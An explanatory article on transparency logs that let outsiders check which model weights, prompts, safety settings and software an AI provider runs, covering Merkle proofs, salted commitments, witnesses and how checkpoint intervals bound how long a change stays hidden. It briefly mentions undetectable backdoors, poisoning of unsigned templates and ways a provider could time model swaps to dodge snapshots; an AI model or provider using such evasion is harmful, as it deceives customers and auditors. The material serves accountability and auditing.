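# Transparency logs for AI providers: how often to publish, and how to detect conflicting versions of the log

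## How a transparency log works and why an AI provider might keep one

A transparency log is a list of records that only grows and lets outsiders detect if its operator removes, alters or reorders an entry. Web browsers have relied on such logs for about a decade to police the certificates that identify websites. Apple, Meta and Google now run them for some of their AI services. An AI provider, meaning a company that runs a model on its own servers and gives others access to it, can use a log to record which model weights (the numbers that training produces), instructions and server software it has deployed.

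Without a transparency log, customers of a hosted model see only the text they send and the text they get back. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, from the research nonprofit TAIRC, gives the example of a public agency that evaluates a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The provider may have updated the model, or the name the agency used may be an alias that moves to each new version. The safety rules or available tools may have changed. The difference may also come from the model's random sampling or a faulty test. The agency cannot tell which explanation is right from two sets of answers alone. A regulator who approved Friday's model and a firm that built a product on it have the same difficulty.

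Customers cannot tell from a model's name which version they are using. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-6 Luna behind the free ChatGPT with a new one under the same name, and announced the change. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports from OpenAI's safety document that the new version made more factual errors on all six metrics. Some providers also offer dated identifiers that they promise never to change, but customers have to trust them to keep that promise.

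Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes that providers had not announced. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address) and recorded the probabilities of the model's most likely first tokens, or word fragments. A lasting shift in those probabilities means that something in the system has changed. They found 37 suspected changes across 7 of the 10 providers. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where one might expect the most stability. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. The changes remain "suspected" because no provider would confirm them. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In a second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and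 colleagues (2026) used only the text of the answers and found persistent changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's changelog explains one of the eight, recording that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

Tests like these are good at detecting that something changed, but they do not reveal what. Switching to a new graphics chip can affect the results much as a new model would. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a test for providers that quietly substitute cheaper models, notes that honest providers also shift a model's outputs through undocumented settings. *AgentProv* (2026) found that when a provider adds its own instructions to each request, tests based on the text of the answers can wrongly indicate that it swapped the model.

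So an honest provider has its own reason to keep a record that others can check. It can do this without revealing its weights. In the auditing scheme that *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes, the provider publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint at deployment that binds it to a particular model while keeping the model confidential. A record might also help in a dispute. Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control*, mentions a consolidated class action in a California federal court alleging that Anthropic degraded its paid Claude plans between March 4 and May 6, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, had traced users' complaints to three dated changes in its products: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic adds that it had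 trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its account is detailed and may well be complete, but customers have nothing to check it against.

Some providers will see the same feature as a drawback. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 deliberately gave less effective help with some AI-development requests, and that this was "not visible to the user". Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the document it published with the model. After criticism, it decided to make the restriction visible. A provider that had promised to record every such safeguard would have had to enter this one in the log or break its promise.

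### Building the tree by hand

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte digest whether the input is a sentence or a file of model weights that fills a disk. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the signer cannot plausibly disown the message later.

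With these two tools alone, a provider could sign a digest of its whole list of records every day, but anyone who wanted to check a single record would have to download the whole list. Transparency logs avoid this with a Merkle tree, a binary tree of hashes. The construction below follows *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), which specifies version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, the log system for web certificates.

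Take a log with four entries, E1 to E4, say the digests of four successive versions of a model. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. Hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs until one value remains:

```
L1 = H(0 ‖ E1)    L2 = H(0 ‖ E2)    L3 = H(0 ‖ E3)    L4 = H(0 ‖ E4)

N12 = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)
N34 = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)

R4  = H(1 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)

              R4
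            /    \
         N12      N34
         / \      / \
       L1   L2  L3   L4
```

R4 is the root. If anyone alters E2, then L2 changes, hence N12, hence R4. Swapping E1 and E2 changes the root too, because the order of the inputs matters. (The leading 0 and 1 keep entries apart from inner nodes. Without them an attacker could pass off the pair L1 ‖ L2 as if it were an entry.)

Suppose a customer holds R4 and wants to know whether E3 is in the log. The operator sends two hashes, L4 and N12. The customer hashes E3 to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get N34, combines N12 with N34, and compares the result with R4. If they match, E3 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require the customer to see the other three entries. To "prove" a false entry, the operator would have to find different inputs that also produce R4, which the hash function makes infeasible.

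Next the log grows to six entries. For a list whose length is not a power of two, the rule is to split it at the largest power of two below its length, here into four and two:

```
L5 = H(0 ‖ E5)    L6 = H(0 ‖ E6)

N56 = H(1 ‖ L5 ‖ L6)

R6  = H(1 ‖ R4 ‖ N56)
```

The four-entry tree is the left half of the six-entry tree, so the operator can show that the new log extends the old one by sending a single hash, N56, as a consistency proof. A customer who kept R4 computes H(1 ‖ R4 ‖ N56) and checks that it equals R6. If the operator had rewritten E2 in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would have a different root, and no value sent in place of N56 would make the customer's result match R6.

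Starting from four entries is a convenient case. A customer who last looked when the log had three entries holds R3 = H(1 ‖ N12 ‖ L3), which does not appear in the larger tree. The consistency proof from three entries to six takes four hashes: L3, L4, N12 and N56. The customer first rebuilds R3 from N12 and L3 to check that these are the hashes behind the old root, then combines them with L4 and N56 to build R6.

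An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and the number of levels is the base-2 logarithm of the log's size, rounded up. A consistency proof needs at most one more. For a million entries, the limits are 20 and 21 hashes, or 640 and 672 bytes with SHA-256, while a list of a million digests takes 32 megabytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so an inclusion proof for a billion entries needs at most 30. Logs of this kind existed before they were used for certificates. *Right to History* (2026), a paper on logging the actions of AI agents, credits Crosby and Wallach with an earlier tamper-evident log that needed about 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events, and Laurie and colleagues describe their own tree as essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's.

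The operator publishes the root of the tree and the number of entries, which determines the tree's shape. It signs the two together, usually with the time, and the result is called a checkpoint. If the operator signs two checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots, anyone who holds both has evidence of conflicting versions of the log that any third party can verify.

With such a log, the agency from the Friday test would have kept Friday's checkpoint and an inclusion proof for the model version then in service. On Monday it would fetch the new checkpoint and a consistency proof, and read the entries added in between. A new weights digest among them would show that the Friday results belong to an earlier version. If the entries showed no change, the agency could rule out a logged update as the cause, but it would still have to consider changes the provider made after the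 latest checkpoint or never logged.

### Who checks what

Several parties take part, and a log is worth little unless most of them do their share.

| Party | Its part in an AI provider's log | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Runs the model and submits entries | That the log has included its entries, and that nobody else has submitted entries in its name |
| Log operator | Keeps the list, signs checkpoints and answers requests for proofs | That each submission has the form the log accepts |
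| Client | The customer's software | The signature on the checkpoint, the inclusion proof for the version in use, and consistency with the last checkpoint it saw |
| Monitor | Reads the entries as they arrive | That the entries produce the signed root, and that none of them should not be there |
| Witness | Countersigns checkpoints | That each checkpoint extends the last one it signed |
| Auditor | A regulator, evaluator or researcher from outside | Any of the above, and whether the running system matches the log |

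An AI provider can operate its own log because the proofs do not depend on the operator's honesty. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who has written guides to building such logs, describes clients that accept an entry only after verifying its inclusion proof. Certificate Transparency is less strict, since a browser may save time by accepting a log's signed promise to include a certificate within a set period, called the merge delay.

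Laurie and colleagues require a monitor to inspect every new entry in each log it watches. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that an ordinary log offers no way to prove that a search has returned every match. A monitor that relied on the operator's search service to find the entries about one customer or one model could therefore miss the entry it was looking for.

Inclusion and consistency proofs cannot show that everyone sees the same log. An operator can keep two logs, each consistent in itself, and show one to customers and the other to monitors, and every proof will verify. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues say that users must treat a log as a trusted third party until they have a way to compare what they have seen. Witnesses provide one. Valsorda, quoted in *building a transparent keyserver*, describes them as independent services whose countersignatures assure a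 client that it is not seeing a split view, unless enough of them collude with the log.

All of these checks test the operator's conduct, except for half of the monitor's job, which is judging whether an entry is acceptable. People forget this half most easily. A customer who has verified an inclusion proof may think the software has passed inspection, but the proof shows only that the operator has added it to the log, and as transparency.dev puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs."

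Who can judge a log entry depends on what it contains. Only the owner of a web domain knows whether a certificate for that domain is genuine. But anyone can check that the Go programming language's log of software packages never lists the same version of a package with two different digests. Anyone can also check the firmware log of the USB armory, a small computer, by rebuilding the firmware from its published source and comparing digests. An AI provider's log will have entries of both kinds. Outsiders can read and criticise a system prompt (the standing instructions a provider puts before the user's text) if the log holds it in full. If the log holds only a digest of secret weights, they can tell that the weights have changed but not whether the change was an improvement.

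### Where the design came from

Certificate Transparency grew out of failures in both security and record-keeping. A certificate authority is a company that vouches for the identity of websites, and browsers trust several hundred of them to do this for any site. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. On August 28, somebody used a fraudulent certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar had known of the break-in since at least July 19. Its records did not cover all the fraudulent certificates, so the full number may never be known. By September 20, the company was bankrupt. Google's engineers responded with a public log of certificates, in which domain owners can find any certificate they did not order.

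### Detection without prevention

A log like this would not have kept the intruders out of DigiNotar. Laurie and colleagues write that logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance" and only let interested parties detect it. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, write that such systems in general cannot stop a malicious act, but that observers can later produce evidence of it, and the prospect of that evidence may deter some people from trying.

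The value of a transparency log depends on what happens after detection. The evidence goes unused if nobody reads the log, and reading it a year late helps only to reconstruct the harm. For certificates the consequences are fairly clear, since the certificate authority can revoke the certificate and browser makers can stop trusting the authority. An AI provider that has served a worse model for a week faces complaints, perhaps a lawsuit, or a regulator if one has jurisdiction, but none of these undoes the week of worse service.

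A second condition is that the misconduct must leave an entry in the log. Certificate Transparency relies on browsers for this. Once browsers refuse certificates that no log has accepted, an attacker has to log a false certificate to use it. A log alone does not force an AI provider to record what it runs. The provider can swap the model's weights without logging the change and keep publishing checkpoints that pass every test in the table except the auditor's comparison with the running system. To prevent this, clients have to refuse any server that cannot show it is running logged software, for instance through attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware about the software it has loaded.

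Even a truthful and complete log of weights shows little about their quality. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between cryptography and AI, warns that a hash of a model's weights identifies the model but doesn't make it trustworthy. It adds that no generally effective method exists for finding a backdoor (behaviour that someone planted during training), even with access to the weights. If Monday's digest matches Friday's and the server really does run the logged file, the agency tested the same weights both times, with any flaws that Friday's test missed still in them.

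## What goes into an AI provider's log

A service can change even if the digest of its model weights stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes that providers make after release into three layers. The model layer covers new weights and compressed versions of them. The system layer covers system prompts, safety classifiers, search tools and the routing of requests between models. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its programming interface. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they studied published information that would let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the provider's safety evaluation, although seven published safety measurements.

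A log of weights alone would leave most of this gap open. The table lists eight kinds of record that a provider could log. (Meta logs its own selection, which a later section covers.)

| Record | What the provider hashes | Who can check it later | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model files that the servers load | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise an auditor with access to the files | At each release or recompression |
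| System prompt | The text, with a random salt if it is secret | Anyone, if the provider publishes it; otherwise whoever receives the text and the salt | Whenever staff edit it |
| Server software | Programs, settings and templates | Anyone who can inspect the programs or rebuild them from source | With each deployment |
| Safety configuration | Classifiers, thresholds and routing rules | A regulator or auditor bound to secrecy | Irregularly, and quickly after an incident |
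| Evaluation results | The report, the test items and the digest of the tested model | Readers of the report, and holders of the test items | With each evaluation |
| Training data | All the items, under one commitment | Someone asking about a particular item | Once per training run |
| Conversations | Question, answer, model version and time | The user, or anyone the user shows them to | With every exchange |
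| Agent actions | Who did what, to what, and when | The person the agent works for | With every action |

A provider has to log the weight files its servers actually load. A host may store each number in fewer bits to save memory, a process called quantization, and a digest of the original weights does not cover the compressed copy. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosting companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that publishes the number format for each model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough for a third party to rebuild the compressed file from the original and compare digests. After Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the compression used for each part, they could rebuild seven of eight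 files from four of the repositories byte for byte. So a log entry should include digests of both the original and compressed weights, along with the exact steps and settings used to produce the compressed copy.

The server software includes the templates that wrap a user's text before it reaches the model, and these are easy to forget. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the common practice of signing only the weights or program packages, which means templates and configuration files can be changed later. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs stops the attack.

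Providers have a good reason to keep safety settings secret, since a published threshold helps people get round it. They can still log a commitment to those settings that only a regulator may open. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to log a disclosure within a fixed period of any change to classifiers, system prompts, tools or routing. With routing, the model that answers may not be the one the customer chose. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes a receipt for each answer that lists both models, anything the provider has withheld, and the reason for withholding it.

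Evaluation results are useful only if they can be tied to a specific model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks developers whether they tested a version other than the one they released and whether they left out any results. Abraham and Bucknall found that only Anthropic names the exact version it evaluated. Even Anthropic reports some dangerous-capability figures as the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. A provider could log a digest of its test plan before running the tests. An auditor who later saw the plan could tell if the report omitted a planned test, but not if the provider had run other tests in private.

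Conversations and agent actions produce far more entries than the other records. In PunkGo, the prototype that *Right to History* describes, each entry holds the actor, the type of action, its target, a hash of the details, the time and a sequence number. The prototype handles about 400 actions a second, with a median delay under 1.3 milliseconds. For hosted models, *IMMACULATE* proposes that the provider return a commitment to the model's raw output scores with each answer, so that an auditor can check the scores later. Storing those scores takes about 1 kilobyte per token.

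In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs a record for a single decision. It contains digests of the submitted application, the cleaned-up text the model read, the model, and the scoring rubric, along with the output and the time. Secure hardware signs the record, which an appeals board can check without revealing the rubric to applicants.

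### Why a guessable text needs a salt

Nobody can work backwards from a digest to a text, but anyone can guess the text, hash the guess and compare. A system prompt may be only a few sentences long, and a safety setting may be a single number. If the setting has a thousand possible values, an ordinary laptop can hash them all in under a second and find the one that matches. Someone who extracted last month's prompt from a chatbot can try likely edits until one matches this month's digest. Anyone with a leaked prompt can also hash it, and a match proves that the prompt is genuine.

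*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026), a scheme for documenting how researchers use AI, replaces prompts and responses with hashes so that they can be checked without exposing the text. This works for long, unpredictable texts. But the scheme also releases the prompt templates, so to recover a prompt, a reader may only have to guess what filled the blanks and confirm the guess against the hash.

The solution is to add randomness. The provider draws a random 32-byte string r, the salt, keeps it secret and logs

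```
C = H(r ‖ text)
```

C, the hash of the text and a random value r, is a commitment to the text. An outsider trying to guess the text would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values. The provider cannot switch to another text later, because it would need to find a second input with the same hash. To open the commitment, the provider gives the auditor r and the text, and the auditor recomputes C.

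Each entry needs a fresh salt. If the provider reused one, returning to an old prompt would produce the same digest as before, and opening one entry would expose all the others to guessing. Even a fresh salt does not hide the date of a change. The provider also has to keep its salts safe, because nobody can open a commitment without them. A provider under investigation could claim to have lost a salt, so a regulator might require it to deposit a copy of each one with a third party when it logs the entry.

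A hash of secret weights needs no salt, since nobody can guess billions of numbers. But if a company sells access to someone else's open model under its own brand, anyone can identify the model by hashing open models and finding the one that matches the log. The company may consider this a leak, though its customers probably won't.

### A sample entry

This is what an entry for a model release might contain. The provider and all the values are invented.

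| Field | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | model release | Lets monitors apply the right rules |
| Name | example-chat | The name customers use in requests |
| Version | 2026-11-30 | Separates this release from others under the same name |
| Replaces | entry 4117 | Lets a monitor follow the releases back in order |
| Active from | 30 November 2026, 09:00 UTC | The time from which the provider serves this version |
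| Original weights | 51c0… | Digest of the uncompressed files |
| Served weights | e27a… | Digest of the files that the servers load |
| Compression recipe | 08bd… | Digest of the tool version and settings, for anyone repeating the compression |
| Digest method | SHA-256, 1 GB chunks | Lets a checker compute the same digests |
| Server software | 94f3… | Digest of programs, settings and templates |
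| System prompt | c61e… (salted) | Commitment to the text |
| Safety configuration | 3ad8… (salted) | Commitment to classifiers, thresholds and routing rules |
| Evaluation report | 7b09… | Digest of a report that names the served weights |
| Training data | d452… | Commitment to the training items |
| Signer | Example AI release team | The identity responsible for the entry |
| Signature | 1f6c… | Covers all the other fields |

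The log then hashes the signed entry into its tree. If the provider edits the system prompt the next day, it can add a short entry with a commitment to the new prompt and a reference to this release.

### Event logs and snapshot logs

An event log records every change or use as it happens. A snapshot log records only the state of the system at chosen moments, such as the first of each month. Both can pass every consistency proof, even though a snapshot log omits what happened between snapshots.

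DeepSeek's public release notes provide an example. Customers have used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten successive releases behind it over nineteen months. An event log would have an entry for each. A log of snapshots taken at the start and every six months after that would have only four entries, so it would miss at least six of the ten releases. A customer with a complaint about an answer from month eight could look up which releases were running in months six and twelve, but not which one produced the answer. If a company switched to a cheaper model and back between two snapshots, its log would show the same digest twice, with no record of the switch.

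Snapshots are easier to produce, because the provider only has to inspect its servers at set times. For an event log, it has to connect every tool that can change the live system to the log, and an engineer who bypasses those tools leaves no entry. PunkGo avoids this problem by sending every agent action through one program, which alone writes to the log. But someone with full control of the computer can stop that program, alter the stored records and rebuild the tree, so the user also needs to store the tree's roots with a third party. A snapshot's chance of catching a hidden change depends on the publication interval, which the next section covers.

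### Signing models and committing to training data

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) covers models that people download. An attacker who gets into a publisher's account can replace its model with a malicious one, and earlier researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. Hugging Face lets publishers sign uploads with their own keys, but fewer than 2% of its models are signed this way.

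Meiklejohn and colleagues use Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software that spares publishers from looking after long-term keys. It works as follows:

1. The publisher logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that proves the publisher's identity.
2. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity. The certificate typically lasts about ten minutes.
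4. The software hashes the model and signs the digest.
5. It sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.
6. The publisher uploads the model with a bundle containing this evidence.

The publisher can then discard the private key. Users can check the bundle offline, and a publisher who monitors Rekor can spot signatures in its name that it did not make. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models and datasets, packages its evidence the same way. It puts a statement about the files in an envelope with the signature, then puts the envelope in a bundle with the certificate or public key.

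Hashing takes nearly all the time. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing a 1-terabyte file took 800 seconds, about a fifth of the time needed to save it, and signing added roughly half a second. The software hashes large files in chunks of 1 gigabyte and then hashes the list of results. A checker who uses another chunk size gets a different digest for the same file, so the sample entry names the method. NVIDIA already signs the models in its catalogue in a format based on Sigstore's bundles. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up by hand the check on models their servers download.

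Meiklejohn and colleagues also show how a developer could commit to its training data. Suppose a novelist asks whether a developer trained on a certain book, and the developer wants to reveal nothing beyond the answer. If its Merkle tree were in alphabetical order, proving the book's absence would reveal the items on either side of the gap. Meiklejohn and colleagues instead compute each item's position with a verifiable random function, which only the holder of a secret key can compute but whose results anyone can check. Each leaf is a salted hash, H(D, r), of an item D. To prove that the book is absent, the developer shows that nothing occupies the position where it would have to be. Committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds.

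These proofs work only for exact matches. A copy of the book with one extra space is a different item in a different position. A developer that commits to whole datasets cannot answer questions about single books. Meiklejohn and colleagues also note that a developer could commit to data other than what it used. Proving what went into training is a separate problem, covered in a later section.

### Linking the stages of production

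Sigstore's signature covers the finished model. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) also logs the steps that produced it: data processing, training, evaluation and deployment. At each stage, a program running alongside the main software hashes all inputs and outputs. The stage runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. A key from that environment signs a record of the inputs, outputs and software.

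Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a deployed model back to its evaluation, training run and data. If someone later alters the data record, its hash will no longer match the one in the training record. Each stage can have its own Merkle tree that includes the root of the previous stage's tree, so the auditor does not have to search one huge log.

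Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype of Atlas on Rekor and Intel's secure hardware. Using it while fine-tuning (further training) two models, BERT and a BGE reranker, made training take less than 8% longer. They call the measurements preliminary, and these jobs were far smaller than training a leading model, which needs thousands of graphics chips. They identify support for attestation on such chips as one of the remaining gaps. Atlas also assumes an honest log operator, so a provider that ran its own log would still need witnesses.

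### Logging conversations that branch and disappear

Conversations do not fit well into an ordinary transparency log. They are private, so public monitors cannot read them. Users also edit old questions, ask for new answers, delete chats and switch between devices. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, short for Verifiable Conversation Transcript, give each account its own structure with three levels:

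```
exchange          = H(previous exchange ‖ question ‖ answer ‖ model settings
                      ‖ file details ‖ time)
conversation root = Merkle root over the last exchange of each branch
account root      = Merkle root over all the conversation roots
```

The user and the server both sign the account root. If the user asks for a new answer to an old question, a second branch starts at that point and the first answer stays in the record. If the user deletes a conversation, the server can erase the text but replaces the conversation root with a hash of a deletion label, the old root and the time. This leaves evidence that the conversation existed and of when the user deleted it.

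A consistency proof shows that old entries have stayed the same, so it cannot cover such changes, where even a new message replaces a leaf. The user's device therefore checks each update itself. The server sends the new exchange and the hashes needed to get from the old account root to the new one. The device recomputes the new root and signs it only if the result matches. After that, neither the server nor the user can pass off an altered conversation as the original. A device must have the latest account root before it can delete anything, so that a deletion on a laptop does not conflict with a new message from a phone.

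Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on a single PC. With 20 conversations and about 21 kilobytes per exchange, the hashes and signatures added 0.9% to storage. With test messages of about 41 bytes, they took roughly three times as much space as the text, because their size hardly depends on message length. With the longer exchanges, an update took 8.5 to 9.1 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 58.3 milliseconds. These times exclude running the model, the network and the disk, but a user waiting several seconds for an answer would not notice the measured delays.

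The server signs the model name in each exchange, but the signature doesn't prove that the name is correct. If the model settings included the digest of the served weights from the provider's public log, a user could tie a conversation to a particular release.

### The limits of a digest

A digest does not describe a model's behaviour, and a harmless change can produce a new one. Liu and Tsai found that the same compression can produce different bytes on different computers. One compiler setting removed the differences on all the machines they tested and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%. A new digest after such a change would give customers no reason to worry. But a deliberate edit also produces a new digest, and Liu and Tsai found that their statistical test for tampering could miss a targeted edit.

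Matching digests can also mislead. Someone can prepare the original weights so that compressing them by the stated recipe produces a harmful model, and every digest and recipe will still be correct.

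## How the publication interval sets the time a provider can hide a change

Outsiders learn nothing from an entry until the provider publishes a checkpoint that covers it, and someone must then read the new entries and act on them. Suppose a provider publishes a checkpoint at 09:00 on a Monday, then moments later replaces a model's weights and logs the change. A witness takes a minute to countersign each checkpoint. The customers' monitor looks for new checkpoints every hour, and the person who receives its alerts has 24 hours to act. The table shows what happens to the entry under two publication schedules, assuming the longest possible waits.

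| Stage | Checkpoint once a day | Checkpoint every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Event: the provider swaps the weights | Monday 09:00 | Monday 09:00 |
| Submission: its software sends an entry to the log | Monday 09:00 | Monday 09:00 |
| Inclusion: the log operator adds the entry to the tree | Monday 09:00 | Monday 09:00 |
| Signing: the operator signs the new root | Tuesday 09:00 | Monday 09:01 |
| Publication: outsiders can fetch the checkpoint | Tuesday 09:00 | Monday 09:01 |
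| Countersigning: the witness adds its signature | Tuesday 09:01 | Monday 09:02 |
| Reading: the monitor fetches the new entry | Tuesday 10:01 | Monday 10:02 |
| Response: a person acts on the alert | Wednesday 10:01 | Tuesday 10:02 |

The time from the top row to the bottom is the concealment window, the longest time between a hidden change and an outsider's response to it. It is the sum of four waits:

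```
W = P + C + M + R

P = publication interval        M = monitor's polling interval
C = countersigning delay        R = response time

Daily:         24 h  + 1 min + 1 h + 24 h = 49 h 1 min
Every minute:  1 min + 1 min + 1 h + 24 h = 25 h 2 min
```

These figures are worst cases. On average, a change made at a random moment stays hidden for half the publication interval plus half the polling interval, or about 36.5 hours on the daily schedule and 24.5 hours on the other schedule.

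Publishing every minute instead of every day, or 1,440 times as often, therefore only halves the window. Going from daily to hourly checkpoints shortens it by 23 hours, going from hourly to every minute shortens it by another 59 minutes, and going from there to every second shortens it by less than a minute. Nearly all of the remaining window is the response time, which more frequent publishing cannot shorten.

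The interval matters much more if the response is automatic. The agency that tested a model on Friday could set its software to stop sending requests as soon as its monitor finds an unfamiliar weights digest. R is then close to zero, and the window is about 25 hours with daily checkpoints and 62 minutes with checkpoints every minute.

Assuming that people respond within 24 hours is fair, and perhaps optimistic. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a rota of Google security engineers who aim to respond within 24 hours when a certificate log misbehaves. Few customers of an AI provider will have a similar team, and even specialists can take far longer. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service without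 permission. Fina put them in public logs, where anyone could find them, yet one issued on 24 May 2025 stayed valid for 102 days. Even if the log had taken a full day to publish that certificate, faster publication would have shortened this period by at most one day.

Cloudflare runs a monitoring service for its customers, but its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had not turned on alerts for all its own domains, because it had too little filtering to handle the volume. When outsiders reported the certificates, staff misjudged the first two reports, and Fina revoked the certificates about 49 hours after the first report. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

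The formula holds only if the provider logs the change when it happens and publishes on time. A provider that never logs a change can hide it until somebody tests the running system. Late publication is easier to detect. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the original specification for certificate logs, requires an operator with no new entries to sign the old root again with a fresh timestamp. A monitor can therefore treat a missing checkpoint as a fault instead of assuming that nothing has changed.

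### The unpublished tail

The entries added since the latest published checkpoint are the log's unpublished tail. A consistency proof compares two checkpoints that outsiders already hold, and no outsider holds a root that covers the tail. The operator can therefore still delete, alter, reorder or invent entries in it, and every later proof will verify once the operator publishes a root over the revised list.

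The tail, meaning the entries added since the last published root, can be as large as the rate of new entries times the publication interval. A log of usage events could easily reach 1,000 entries a second. At that rate, the provider could rewrite up to 60,000 entries if it publishes a root every minute, 3.6 million if it publishes hourly, and 86.4 million if it publishes daily. A log of model releases may have no tail for weeks, but when it does, the single entry in it may be the one a customer needs.

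Some systems try to protect these entries with an internal hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Altering an entry breaks the link to the next, but the operator holds all the entries and can recompute every later link. *CATP* (2026), a prototype that authorises and records AI agents' actions, takes about 20 microseconds per entry to check its chain and hash the entries into a tree. At that speed, an operator could rebuild an hour's 3.6 million entries in just over a minute.

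*CATP* also includes a test of cutting entries off the end of a log. The log had 600 entries, and an outsider held checkpoints for the first 200 and the first 400. A log cut to 350 entries passed the internal check, but the checkpoint at 400 exposed the cut. A log cut to 550 entries passed both checks because no checkpoint covered the last 200 entries.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log of AI agents' actions, without repairing the hash chain afterwards. The chain alone caught nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the final entry because there was no later entry to expose it. When the attacker built a second branch with its own valid links, the chain and the tree caught none of the ten attempts. All ten failed once the recorder had anchored its roots, meaning that it had sent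 them to an outside record (here a public blockchain) that it could not change.

Countersigning does not protect the newest entries either. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording individual AI decisions, points out that a witness can rule out truncation only up to the last point it signed.

If the provider signs a receipt for each entry and gives it to the customer concerned, it can no longer safely drop even entries added since the last publication, because the customer can later demand proof that the entry is in the log. Receipts don't protect entries that have no such customer, like a change to the system prompt.

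### The chance that a snapshot records a change

The publication interval of an event log determines when outsiders learn of a change, while the interval between snapshots in a snapshot log also determines whether they learn of it. If a provider takes a snapshot every T hours and undoes a change after d hours, the chance that a snapshot captures the change is d/T when d is less than T, assuming the change starts at a random point in the cycle. A change that lasts at least T hours is certain to be captured. A six-hour change therefore has a 6/24, or 25%, chance of appearing in a daily snapshot log, and is certain to appear in an hourly one.

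A provider that wants to hide a change will choose when to start it, rather than start at random. If it knows the schedule and d is shorter than T, it can start just after one snapshot and finish before the next, and the chance of detection falls to zero. Providers usually take their own snapshots, so they will know the schedule. Hourly snapshots would still catch a cheaper model that runs for six unbroken hours. But a provider that can switch models within a minute could run the cheaper one for 58 minutes of every hour and restore the promised one for each snapshot.

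The remedy is to take snapshots at random times, at an average rate of r an hour. In a very short time δ, the chance of a snapshot is rδ and the chance of none is 1 − rδ. A change of d hours contains d/δ such moments, so the chance of escaping all of them is

```
(1 − rδ)^(d/δ)  →  e^(−rd)   as δ shrinks,

so the chance of recording the change is  1 − e^(−rd)
```

For the six-hour change, rd is 0.25 with one snapshot a day on average and 6 with one an hour.

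| Snapshots | Chance of recording a six-hour change |
|---|---|
| Daily, provider does not know the time | 25% |
| Daily, provider knows the time | 0 |
| Random, one a day on average | 22% |
| Hourly, known or not | Certain, if the change is unbroken |
| Random, one an hour on average | 99.8% |

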